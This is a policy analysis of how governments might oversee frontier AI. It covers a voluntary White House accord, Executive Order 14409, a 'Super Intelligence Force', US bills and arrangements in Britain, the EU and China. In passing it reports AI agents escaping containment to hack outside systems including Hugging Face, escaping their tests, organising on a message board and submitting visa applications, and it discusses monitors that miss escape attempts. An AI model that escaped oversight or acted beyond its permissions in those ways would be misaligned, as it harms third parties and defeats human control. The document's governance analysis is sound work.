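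None of the four layers gives one company the right to inspect another, although Trump predicted that the companies would be "policing each other" (quoted in Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). A company may therefore choose its auditor before anyone has settled the standards the auditor will apply.

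Much of the accord describes what the companies already did. In *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, Deutscher (2026) points out that the leading developers already had controls like those in the first layer, and that OpenAI's still failed to keep its agents off the internet before the attack on Hugging Face.

The board committee could make more of a difference. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A safety team that reports to independent directors can bypass such executives. This would help with warnings that build up over months, but a committee that meets quarterly can't manage an attack that unfolds in a week.

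Developers also cooperate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. The forum publishes guidance on testing and safeguards, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. A network like this could pass a victim's question to several large developers within an hour, which would have helped Hugging Face in July. But it depends on members choosing to answer, and it has no authority over companies that haven't joined.

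### Could company law make the promises binding?

The accord may have more legal force than its wording suggests, because audits and board reports create evidence. US securities law forbids companies from misleading investors about facts that matter to investment decisions. Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company are publicly traded, and Anthropic has been preparing to list.

Suppose an auditor tells a company's board that the company's monitoring misses a third of attempted escapes by its AI models, and the company then assures investors that the monitoring is reliable. If a model escapes and the share price falls, shareholders can use the audit to argue that the company knew the monitoring was unreliable. Without an audit, that would be much harder to prove.

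Directors also have duties under company law. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder to sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a deadly listeria outbreak. The shareholder alleged that the board had no system for overseeing food safety. An AI company's directors would find it hard to defend having no system for overseeing model safety after their company had publicly promised one. If a board committee ignored a clear warning, shareholders could use the record of that warning as evidence against the directors.

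This argument is sound, but securities law gives the public only limited protection. It requires companies to be honest with investors, and a company can be honest about a danger without reducing it. According to Basu, Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". That warning may protect Anthropic from a claim that it hid the risk. Courts also tend to dismiss claims based on vague statements such as "we take safety seriously", and shareholders usually sue only after the damage is done.

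The argument also depends on the quality of the audits. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls, agree to examine only some of them and then issue a favourable report. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter standards, but the criticism is fair. In financial auditing, the law defines independence, and after the Enron scandal Congress created a public body to inspect the auditors. AI safety auditing has no equivalent. A company worried about lawsuits also has a reason to prefer a narrow audit, since it would put fewer problems on record.

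### Requirements set by the state

One argument for state requirements is that a company decides for itself whether it has kept a voluntary promise. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told Rugaber and colleagues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competition between developers would reduce the harm to Americans. OpenAI accepts part of this argument, stating in its blueprint for federal policy that companies should not decide alone. A developer can have mixed motives for supporting common rules, because they would also bind its rivals, and a large company can afford the paperwork more easily than a small one.

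Under this approach the state has to decide what developers must show, check whether they have shown it, and have some power over those that have not. It doesn't need to know how to build a frontier model. A law might require developers only to report test results and incidents. A stricter one might add audits by approved outsiders or forbid the release of a dangerous model without permission. Several bills before Congress would introduce such requirements.

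Aviation shows why a rule can help even companies that want to be safe. In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026), Nick Reese, a former Department of Homeland Security official, suggests that AI companies should measure success as airlines do, by punctuality and the absence of crashes. Airlines can measure success this way partly because the regulator grounds unsafe aircraft whoever owns them, so a careful airline doesn't lose passengers to one that skips maintenance and sells cheaper tickets.

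Aviation regulators have decades of accident reports and tests that predict fairly well whether a wing will hold. AI has no comparable record, and tests of whether a model will behave well in an unfamiliar situation are much less reliable. Requiring developers to pass today's tests might give the public false confidence and encourage companies to train models to pass them. For now, governments have better grounds for requiring developers to report, allow inspection and fix known faults than for certifying models as safe.

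### Executive Order 14409

The United States has a scheme that stands between voluntary promises and state requirements. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, and its text appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to set up the following process:

1. The NSA, the Treasury, the cybersecurity agency CISA and others develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack.
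2. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
4. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
5. The government and the developer choose these partners together, so that operators of essential services can strengthen their defences early.

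Every step that involves a developer is voluntary. The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could offer three days and still take part. The period ends when trusted partners get the model. The public may not get it until weeks later, so officials could have longer in practice. The order does not specify what should happen if the tests go badly, and it rules out using this part to create a licensing system.

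An earlier draft of the order would have asked for more access, up to 90 days, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). The White House withdrew the draft on 21 May after Trump reportedly worried that it would hold back American companies against Chinese competitors. The order seemed abandoned for several days after lobbying by David Sacks, Elon Musk and others, according to *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

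The law firm Jones Walker argues that the government could easily cut the period by two-thirds because those involved saw it more as a burden on competitiveness than as a safeguard. It adds that the order lacks "the ability to say no", which separates oversight from observation. The second criticism is stronger, since a government might shorten a useful test because it considers speed more important. The lost time probably mattered. Theo Bearman, quoted by Rosen and O'Brien in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, notes that outside evaluators have already struggled to reach firm conclusions because developers gave them too little time.

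The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a major developer could decline to take part, or that officials could define covered models too narrowly. It also notes that the order provides no new money, and that the Treasury had not specifically asked for funds for the clearinghouse it must run to coordinate repairs to software flaws. A future president could also cancel the order, as Trump did on his first day back in office with a 2023 Biden order that included some similar tasks. According to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), the new framework can be seen as continuing the voluntary testing commitments that the Biden White House obtained from developers in 2023.

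Outsiders know little about how the framework works in practice. The tests are classified, and the order doesn't require the government to publish which models it has examined or what it found. The government has good reason to classify the tests, because publishing them would show attackers what to aim for and let developers train their models to score well. But it could publish how many models it examined and how long it had access to them on average without helping attackers.

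The attack on Hugging Face would probably have fallen outside the framework even if agencies had finished it by then, because the internal model behind most of the attack had no release date to start the 30 days. Joe O'Brien of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, had warned in June that the NSA should explicitly cover such models. Others at the institute wanted the tests to cover biological and chemical weapons and the automation of AI research, and wanted approved outside evaluators to share the testing.

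The Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models in the same month that Trump signed the order. It used separate legal powers, which the new framework left intact. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how this affects companies' willingness to comply. A developer that voluntarily gives officials early access to its best model might also give them the evidence they need to restrict it, while a rival that does not take part discloses nothing. Requiring all developers to give access would remove this disadvantage.

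### A state-run project

People who want the state to direct development think that imposing requirements on developers leaves a dangerous technology in too many hands. They usually have the Manhattan Project in mind, in which the US Army directed the development of the atomic bomb while universities and companies did much of the work. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a similar programme to reach AGI. In a January 2025 memo, the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with technological competition, argued for a stronger federal role on national security grounds. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (July 2025) considers how to make such a project safe, without taking a position on whether to centralise.

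The main arguments for centralising AI development are that it would improve security and stop developers racing each other. A single project could keep model weights at a few heavily guarded sites, vet everyone who worked there and keep its most dangerous models off commercial networks. With no domestic competitor, it could stop for six months to solve a safety problem without losing customers or investors. Centralising would also make emergencies easier to handle. In the July emergency, officials would have known whom to ask first if the country had had only one frontier developer.

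The historical evidence on security is mixed. The Manhattan Project had strict secrecy and military guards, but the physicist Klaus Fuchs still passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union, which tested its own weapon in 1949. Putting all the secrets in one place gives foreign intelligence services a single target. A state project could probably protect model weights from criminals better than most companies do, but a determined foreign government would have a stronger reason to steal them.

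A national project would end only the race between domestic companies. The 2024 commission wanted the United States to build transformative AI first, so its project would have been a way of racing against China. If China responded with a similar project, the two governments would be as tempted to neglect safety as rival companies are now, and they would publish less about it.

Centralisation could also waste expertise. Some researchers would refuse to work for the military or accept a government salary, and a classified project might exclude foreign nationals who now work at the leading companies. Merging organisations that use different software and methods takes time, so the project might be slowest and most confused in its first year. Some supporters of slowing AI might welcome the delay, but it would work against those who want to centralise in order to win a race.

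A single project's mistakes would also be harder to catch or avoid. Today, researchers at one developer can find a flaw that those at another missed, and customers can switch to another developer's model, as Hugging Face did in July when leading models refused to help. With only one frontier developer, Hugging Face might have had no alternative. If the project chose a faulty alignment method, all its models would share the fault.

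Governments can gain some of the security benefits of merging AI developers without actually merging them. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 directs US agencies to work with industry on protecting data centres and advanced AI, which could include joint testing and technical support, according to the Congressional Research Service. Such help is also easier to withdraw than a state monopoly on frontier AI would be to break up, because a breakup would require its leaders to surrender an unusually powerful tool.

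### Can a company bear a cost that its rivals avoid?

Developers can lead on safety only if they can afford to be more careful than their competitors. Suppose a three-month delay would cost a developer €1 billion if its rivals carried on, but €200 million if they all waited. If its managers think the extra safety is worth €400 million, they will refuse to wait alone but accept a rule that makes everyone wait. This gives even a well-meaning company a reason to want regulation. The companies can't easily write such a rule themselves, because American competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they sell.

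Evidence from 2026 suggests that developers will make small sacrifices on their own but not large ones. OpenAI's September pause was short, though Sam Altman, its chief executive, said on television that the company sometimes chose not to train a model. OpenAI also had reasons other than conscience to pause, since it was trying to restore trust after a series of embarrassing incidents. Anthropic once promised a much longer pause, but now makes it conditional on what its rivals do.

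In September, Amodei, Altman and Musk all said that AI development needed to slow down. Huamani and Chan note that any of the leading companies could in theory have slowed down immediately, but that the proposals for a slowdown relied on cooperation and, to an extent, government. Meanwhile, the commercial rewards grew. According to Basu, Anthropic's prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding.

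A national rule would remove the disadvantage only among companies that the country can regulate. American developers would still worry about Chinese ones, and Trump has repeatedly used that worry to oppose restrictions. The worry is a serious objection to a long compulsory pause, but a much weaker one to audits, incident reports or a 30-day test. These cost little compared with training a frontier model and might help a company find a flaw before a foreign intelligence service does.

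### Can governments acquire the expertise?

Each arrangement needs a different amount of expertise within government. A government that relies on voluntary promises still needs people who can understand the reports it receives. One that sets requirements needs enough testers and engineers to recognise when a company is wrong. A government that runs a frontier project would need thousands of specialists, along with the kind of managers, data centres and working practices that developers have built up over years.

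Governments can probably reach the middle level. Britain has built a testing institute whose staff themselves reported an incident with a Claude model. The NSA already employs hacking experts, so it was a reasonable choice to lead tests of models' hacking ability. However, its staff may know much less about biology or models with hidden goals.

The US government is less prepared when it comes to hiring and security clearances, which O'Brien points out move "at the speed of bureaucracy". O'Brien recommends a reserve of experts who get their clearance in advance and join the government in an emergency. Approved private evaluators could also do some of the routine testing. The state would still need experts to check the evaluators, but fewer than it would need to do that testing itself.

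Government's lack of expertise is a weaker argument for self-regulation than it seems, because the accord also depends on outsiders who can assess a frontier model, and they are as scarce for companies as for governments. Desai notes that technical evaluators understand models and attacks, professional auditors understand controls and evidence, and neither background qualifies someone to assess everything. The shortage is therefore a reason to train more assessors under any arrangement.

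Government inexperience is a much stronger argument against a state-run project than against state testing. A company's own staff may still catch a danger that a weak testing body misses. But if an inexperienced government takes over development, its mistakes go straight into the models, and the people who might have noticed them may have left.

### Which concentration of power is worse?

Under the accord, a handful of executives decide how much risk everyone else will bear. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that it is crucial that the leading companies' intentions match the public's interest. Voters can't remove a chief executive, and most people an escaped model could harm own no shares. Companies can also influence the rules governments write for them, as the lobbying over the June order suggests.

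Governments have police forces and armies, so their control of frontier AI creates a different danger. In the kind of merged project MacAskill and Moorhouse warn about, a leader who controlled the only frontier models might no longer need the cooperation of the soldiers and civil servants who can now refuse an illegal order. Elections and courts limit this danger, but only while voters can still remove leaders and courts can still overrule them.

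Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that even the voluntary June order continues a style of government based on broad executive discretion. The government's treatment of Anthropic, in the Commerce Department's letter and in the contract dispute with the Department of War, gives this criticism some weight. Anyone alarmed by these actions has a reason to prefer written law to informal arrangements. Officials with no defined powers over a dangerous model may use a power that Congress created for another purpose, and a company that wants to challenge them then has fewer clear rules to rely on.

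State requirements divide power better than either alternative, provided that the law specifies what officials can demand, requires them to give reasons and lets courts review their orders. The state can then stop a dangerous release and the company can't hide a serious fault, but only the company controls the model. This can still fail if the regulator grows too close to the industry or the president ignores the courts. A centralised project would be more dangerous under such a president, who would already control the models.

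## Which part of government should be in charge?

If the state is to set requirements for developers and handle emergencies, someone has to make its agencies work together. In the United States, the NSA and the Treasury share the work under Executive Order 14409, while the Commerce Department manages voluntary reviews of new models. None of them can direct the others, which would be a coordinator's job. In their pilot, Mengesha and colleagues found that the ability to mobilise institutions ranked at or near the top under most decision rules, but they did not test who should do the mobilising.

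### What a coordinator needs

A coordinator needs six things:

- authority over other agencies, so that a health ministry or cyber agency has to do its share;
- technical knowledge, to recognise which test results are alarming;
- access to companies' information, including results for unreleased models;
- independence from the companies, and from politicians who would prefer good news;
- a budget it can spend without asking each ministry in turn;
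- continuity, so that plans, contacts and powers remain when people leave.

Authority over ministries can conflict with independence. That authority usually comes from being close to a president or prime minister, and an official that close is rarely independent and may lose all influence after a reshuffle. A regulator whom ministers cannot overrule is more independent and can fine a developer, but it can't order the health ministry to stock medicines.

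The qualities a coordinator most needs depend on the task. If a model copies itself onto Marenian servers on a Saturday night, the coordinator needs authority and information within hours, and independence hardly matters. If Marenia has to judge whether a developer's safety argument is good enough, it may have weeks to decide, and independence and technical knowledge matter most.

### Where the job could go

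The table gives a rough judgement of five possible coordinators, and of dividing the job among the regulators of separate sectors.

| Design | Authority over agencies | Technical knowledge | Company information | Independence | Budget | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's office or special adviser | High while the leader's support lasts | Low | By request | Low | Small | Low |
| Security or intelligence chief | High over security agencies, low elsewhere | High on hacking, lower on other dangers | Secure channels, but companies may be wary | Low | Large | Fairly high |
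| Economic or technology ministry | Low over other ministries | High if it has a testing institute | Mostly by agreement | Moderate, since it also promotes the industry | Moderate | Fairly high |
| Emergency-planning body | Moderate, mainly during a crisis | Low on AI | Very little | Moderate | Small | High |
| New regulator | Low over agencies, high over companies | Takes years to build | High if the law requires it | High if the law protects it | Set by law | High |
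| Sector regulators | None over one another | High on banks or hospitals, low on models | Good on deployers, poor on developers | Varies | Thinly spread | High |

An adviser who speaks for the president can often get a reluctant agency to act with one phone call. However, the adviser has few staff and can request information from companies but cannot require it.

A security chief already has people who understand cyberattacks and can handle secrets. The Federation of American Scientists lists, as one option, a government-wide hub for AI risk that would bring together intelligence, operational planning and policy analysis, modelled partly on the US National Counterterrorism Center. Congress established the centre in 2004, and by law its director can plan operations across government but may not direct how agencies carry them out. In December 2009 a man boarded a flight to Detroit with a bomb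 although several agencies held information about him, and the Senate Intelligence Committee later found that the centre was not organised adequately for its missions. A hub for AI risk could have the same weakness if it collected warnings but could not make agencies act on them. An intelligence chief would also be poorly suited to lead on retraining or unemployment insurance.

Technology ministries often have the government's best AI testers and know the companies well, but they also want the industry to grow. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress separated the two jobs in 1974, after years of complaints that promotion came first.

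Emergency planners know how to rehearse for a crisis and manage one at any hour, but they would need to borrow experts to interpret a model's behaviour. A new regulator could have its own experts and a legal right to see companies' records, but it would take the longest to set up, and the government would need someone else to coordinate in the meantime.

Dividing the job among sector regulators works best for AI in everyday use. A hospital regulator, for example, knows which machines can safely go offline. But the same frontier model may be running in hospitals, banks and water companies at once, and none of their regulators is responsible for it while it is in training. The division also spreads scarce experts thinly. If Marenia gave each of eight regulators one of its eight frontier AI specialists, each regulator would have expert cover for about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, whereas the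 eight working as one team could keep someone on duty all the time.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The United States put an intelligence chief in charge, under the president's office. On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the Force answers to Trump and the White House chief of staff. It is also meant to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies.

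| Leader | Government post | Known task |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Director of national intelligence | Chairs the Force and helps run its working group on the White House accord |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law | Helps lead the Force |
| Emil Michael | Under secretary of war for research and engineering | Designs the system for reporting AI incidents |
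| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management, the government's personnel agency | Consults the energy, manufacturing, security and financial industries |

The wider membership includes the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries, and David Sacks, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). Clayton's new role puts an intelligence official in charge of broad discussions on domestic technology and economic policy (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). He has relevant experience outside intelligence, having chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission during Trump's first term.

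The Force adopted its charter at its first formal meeting on 15 October. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that this began a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI, which would end around 12 February 2027. By then the Force is supposed to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's responsibilities. It also agreed to commission a separate study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, on biosecurity and other research that people could misuse, and on "model control and accountability". The members discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting.

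Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the Force has no statutory authority, no budget and no place in the structure of government. It therefore can't fine a developer or demand its records. Its members can do more through their own agencies. For example, the FTC can investigate a company that misleads consumers, and the Department of War can cancel a contract. A company has good reason to take their requests seriously, but no clear way of knowing which ones it may refuse.

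Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, reports that officials expect Clayton to bring cohesion to the Force much as he does with the intelligence agencies. The comparison makes the Force look stronger than it is. A law defines Clayton's role with the intelligence agencies, and he has a say over their budgets. He has neither advantage when he asks the Treasury and the Department of War to agree on AI.

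They may not agree easily. Curi describes two camps in the administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, then Trump's chief of staff, had worked behind the scenes for some oversight, including the voluntary reviews the Commerce Department had already carried out on leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Sacks and Michael worried more that new regulation would slow development or reduce competition. A coordinator is supposed to resolve such conflicts, and putting both camps in one group at least makes them argue with each other directly. But without authority over either camp, Clayton may have to settle for recommendations that both can accept.

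### Who would a company call?

Michael's task could have the most immediate effect on preparedness. In October, after Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted visa applications to a real government website, the Force demanded that developers disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm quickly. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate late notice. The Force then asked Michael to design a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards).

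Such a system could have helped in July, when law enforcement knew about the attack on Hugging Face but not whose agents were responsible. Hoefer argues that a shared factual record would make AI harms easier to deal with, whatever policy people prefer. But the record will be only as complete as companies make it, and the choice of officials gives companies some reasons to withhold information.

Ferguson had opened an FTC investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over agents that escaped their tests. A developer that reports a new incident to the Force may therefore be giving evidence to the official investigating it. Michael works for the Department of War, which had been in a bitter contract dispute with Anthropic. According to the software company Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, the Force has urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability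 of companies that report critical incidents. Limiting liability would address companies' fear of punishment but not their mistrust.

Michael also has to reduce the number of places a company must call. A day after the Force's first meeting, NIST, the NSA and CISA published guidance asking companies to share information with all three agencies. If Michael adds a fourth recipient, a developer's staff could spend the first hour of an emergency repeating themselves. The obvious improvement is a single phone number, answered at any hour by someone who has a duty to pass the report on. CISA already receives reports of cyberattacks, but it has no seat on the Force.

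A reporting system also does little if nobody investigates the reports. GovAI finds that existing reporting rules do not reliably lead to independent investigations or to lessons for the rest of the industry. Michael's system would need investigators with access to a developer's records, and the Force has no legal power to grant that access.

### Kupor's argument against fixed legislation

The administration is reluctant to ask Congress for such powers because, in Kupor's view, rigid legislation could be obsolete almost at once. He told Curi that the worst mistake would be to assume "a static set of knowledge" and base regulations on it that then have unintended consequences. He suggested that different federal agencies may end up regulating different parts of AI, though he said it was too early to know.

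Kupor is right about detailed rules, which run into the Collingridge dilemma. A statute that listed AI's dangerous abilities in early 2026 might have left out the ability of large groups of agents to organise themselves on a message board. A new agency can also become too focused on the danger Congress created it to fight.

The argument is much weaker against a law that creates a coordinator and gives it access to information, because such a law assumes only that somebody will need to know what frontier models can do. Kupor's position relies on the same assumption, since a government needs a dependable way to get new facts in order to adapt its policy to them.

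Supporters of binding rules add that when disclosure is voluntary, companies decide how much to reveal. In a letter to the Senate on 16 September, before Kupor's interview, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and organisations including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies asked for mandatory safety standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed (ARI, 2026). The letter is persuasive on access and audits but less so on standards, because it doesn't explain how officials would keep them up to date.

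Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, takes a position between the two in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*. He thinks self-regulation can be effective but that safety and public trust also require companies to work with the government and others affected.

### The gap Susie Wiles left

The Force's reliance on individuals became a problem within five weeks of its announcement. For about eight months, Wiles had been the White House's "undisputed AI wrangler" (The Information, *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy*), directing the many departments and agencies that deal with AI policy. On 6 November, days after Republicans lost control of Congress, Trump announced that she would move to his political operation. Her deputy, Stephen Miller, replaced her three days later (Whisnant, 2026, *Stephen Miller takes over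 Trump White House as Susie Wiles shifts roles*).

Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, left later that month. He had been due to run the working group on the White House accord with Clayton. Matishak (2026), in *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*, writes that Miller reportedly pushed for his removal, arguing that he lacked the credentials for the job. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, took over as acting director. The change came during a series of technology failures, including a nationwide halt to flights and disruption to the NSA's classified network. Officials saw no sign of a coordinated attack, but a government especially needs to know who is in charge during such failures.

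The formal arrangements stayed in place after Wiles left. Clayton still chaired the Force, its charter still applied, and the chief of staff's office still received its reports. Wiles herself was harder to replace, because agencies had brought their disputes to her and she could speak for the president. Her departure may also have weakened those who favoured oversight. Meanwhile, companies were preparing to hire the auditors they had promised by 31 December, and one of the two officials due to oversee that work had left.

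Any government can lose an experienced official at a bad moment. A coordinating office with deputies, permanent staff and powers set out in law would lose some influence if its head left, but the remaining staff would still know whom to contact.

### Three bills for a regulator in the Commerce Department

Members of Congress have proposed a more permanent arrangement. As of 4 December 2026, there were three major proposals, none of which had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models, let the government block dangerous ones and leave stronger state laws in place.

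| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed by | Representative Lori Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | A discussion draft with one Republican backer |
| Main difference | Sets no binding federal safety standards | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model | Puts government evaluators inside companies; lets the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow |
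| Main weakness for emergencies | Officials might have to block a model without a standard to point to | The approval step comes too late for models that companies use only internally | Most measures would take 18 months to start |

The attack on Hugging Face shows how much these differences could matter. Requiring approval before release would not by itself have stopped it, because the main model was internal. Evaluators inside OpenAI might have heard about the agents' message board in late May, when an OpenAI team first saw it. That would have depended on where the evaluators worked and whether staff told them, since OpenAI's managers did not know.

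Kupor's objection applies most strongly to the MONITOR Act, because officials can't require approval for advanced models without defining them. It applies less to the FRONTIER Act, which gains flexibility by leaving out binding standards. But a company could more easily challenge a decision to block its model if the law set no standards for the model to meet.

The SAFE AI draft would give the regulator the widest powers, and it includes a rule on developers' liability. Even if Congress passed it in March 2027, most of its measures would not start until September 2028. Some delay is unavoidable, because the regulator would have to recruit evaluators and find a way to protect companies' secrets. Congress could shorten the dangerous part of the wait by requiring incident reports first, which would take far fewer staff.

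The Commerce Department is a sensible home for technical work because it already contains CAISI, the government's testing centre, and manages the voluntary reviews. But one of its main purposes is to promote American business, which gives it the same conflict that the Atomic Energy Commission had. A regulator there would have strong powers over developers but would still need the NSA, the emergency agency and the health department to cooperate. So under any of the three proposals, somebody in the White House would still need to settle disputes.

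Leaving state laws in place protects the public if the federal regulator is slow or weak. But a developer may then have to report the same incident to several state offices as well as the federal regulator. Congress could reduce this work without overriding the states by letting one report satisfy all the reporting requirements.

The sponsors of all three proposals will have to reintroduce their bills after the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The change of majority may help Trahan and Schiff, who are Democrats, but Trump could veto any bill that passes.

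### Britain, the European Union and China

In Britain, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology leads on AI policy and contains the AI Security Institute. The Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, is responsible for emergency planning. Under its *Amber Book* (2025), a guide to crisis management in central government, one department normally leads the response to each emergency, and the Cabinet Office brings ministers together when several departments are involved. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, helps victims of serious cyberattacks.

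Suppose an escaped model attacks British hospitals. The technology department would know most about the model, the cyber centre about the attack and the health department about the hospitals. The Cabinet Office could bring them together within hours. But before the attack, nobody would have been responsible for working out which abilities the four bodies needed together. Mengesha and colleagues identify this gap in British planning. The government could fill it by giving the task to a named official in the Cabinet Office, with testers on loan from the AI Security Institute.

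The European Union has gone furthest in creating a regulator, with firmer powers over developers than any American or British AI body has. Its *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) gives the European Commission sole power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, which it does through its AI Office. The office can demand documents and evaluate models. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market, and to fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

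The AI Office is not an emergency service, though. National governments remain responsible for security, policing and hospitals, and the AI Act doesn't apply to military systems. In June 2025 EU governments agreed on a plan for how national agencies and EU bodies should work together in large cyber crises. The plan would probably cover an AI-assisted attack, and the AI Office would then be one source of expertise among many. The EU rules also do not require an independent investigation after a serious incident, as GovAI points out, so even a regulator with strong powers may rely on the developer's account.

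China divides the work by purpose. In August 2025 its cabinet, the State Council, told the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, to coordinate the "AI Plus" programme for spreading AI through the economy. The Cyberspace Administration of China leads online security work and assesses many AI services before their public launch. It is also the office of a Communist Party commission, so it can draw on the Party's authority over ministries. Under its November 2025 rules, operators of critical infrastructure must report serious cyber incidents within one hour. China's national emergency plan, revised in February 2025, also covers AI risks.

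This system probably beats the other three on authority and speed. It is weaker on independence, since no regulator is likely to contradict the Party leadership in public, and local officials may hesitate to send bad news upwards. After the SARS outbreak of 2002–03, China built a computer system for hospitals to report unusual infections directly to the national health authorities, but hospitals and local officials in Wuhan did not use it promptly for the first Covid-19 cases in December 2019.

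| | AI policy | Frontier model testing | Command in an emergency | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | White House and the Super Intelligence Force | Commerce Department and NSA | Depends on the type of emergency | The Force has no legal powers |
| United Kingdom | Technology department | AI Security Institute | Lead department or Cabinet Office | Nobody owns AI capability planning |
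| European Union | European Commission | AI Office | Mostly national governments | The regulator does not run the emergency response |
| China | Planning agency for adoption, cyberspace regulator for security | Assessments before public launch | Party and State Council leadership | Little independent criticism |

### Does it help to name a lead in advance?

The best precedent for naming a lead early is the Year 2000 problem, when computers that stored years as two digits might have read 2000 as 1900. In February 1998, almost two years before the deadline, President Clinton put John Koskinen, a former senior budget official, in charge of a council of federal agencies, and few serious failures occurred when the date changed. Koskinen had a small staff and could not take over an agency's repairs, but he spoke for the president. Agencies also had to report their progress to the budget office,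 and Congress passed a law that made it safer for companies to share what they knew.

The success of the Y2K effort is encouraging for the Super Intelligence Force, which has a similar design. But some countries that prepared much less also had few failures, so part of the effort may have been unnecessary. Y2K also differed from AI because everyone in 1998 knew the deadline and what had to be repaired. Nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, and an adviser's influence may have faded by then.

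The US response to Covid-19 shows what can happen when a government keeps changing who is in charge. The health secretary chaired the first task force from late January 2020. Vice President Pence took over on 26 February, and the emergency agency FEMA began leading operations in mid-March. States and hospitals that had just learned whom to ask for equipment had to find out again.

Britain had made its health department responsible for pandemic planning years before Covid-19, but the country was still poorly prepared. The pandemic closed schools, borders and businesses, over which the department had no authority. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended ending the lead-department system for emergencies that affect the whole country and making the Cabinet Office responsible for preparing for them. A technology department would likewise lack authority over the sectors affected if an AI emergency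 spread from banks to hospitals.

Naming a lead in advance saves time, but it helps much less if the lead has authority over only its own department or hears bad news late. No government has yet handled a large AI emergency, so these precedents are the best evidence available. They support giving the two main jobs to different bodies. A regulator or technology ministry, with a legal right to companies' information, is best placed to test models and maintain expertise between emergencies. The leader's office or an emergency body should take command when several ministries have to act at once.

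This division creates a new risk that each side will wait for the other to act during the handover. In Marenia, the technology ministry could employ the eight specialists and keep the list of developers' night-time phone numbers, and the emergency agency could command the response. The law would have to specify who declares the emergency, which orders the agency can then give to other ministries, and who takes over if the person in charge has recently resigned.

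## Who should coordinate between countries?

Even if Marenia settles which ministry does what, none of its officials can order a cloud company abroad to shut down a server. Governments need one another's help with four tasks:

- warning other countries about a dangerous model or agent;
- agreeing when an incident has become international, so that they respond together;
- tracing a system through servers in several countries to whoever runs it;
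- keeping one another from cutting safeguards to get ahead.

The first three are mostly practical. Each member of the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty, keeps a contact point open day and night to help the others preserve evidence, and governments could do the same for AI. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* recommends that officials who suspect a foreign link use a technical channel, agreed in advance, before they publicly blame anyone. Governments could use that channel to exchange limited evidence and clarify their intentions. But neither China nor Russia belongs to the Budapest Convention, and Qiao and colleagues name cross-border information exchange and exercises among the clearest gaps in the countries they assessed.

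The fourth task is harder because governments would have to give something up, and no institution has authority over both the United States and China. Each country would need good reason to believe the other was keeping its promises.

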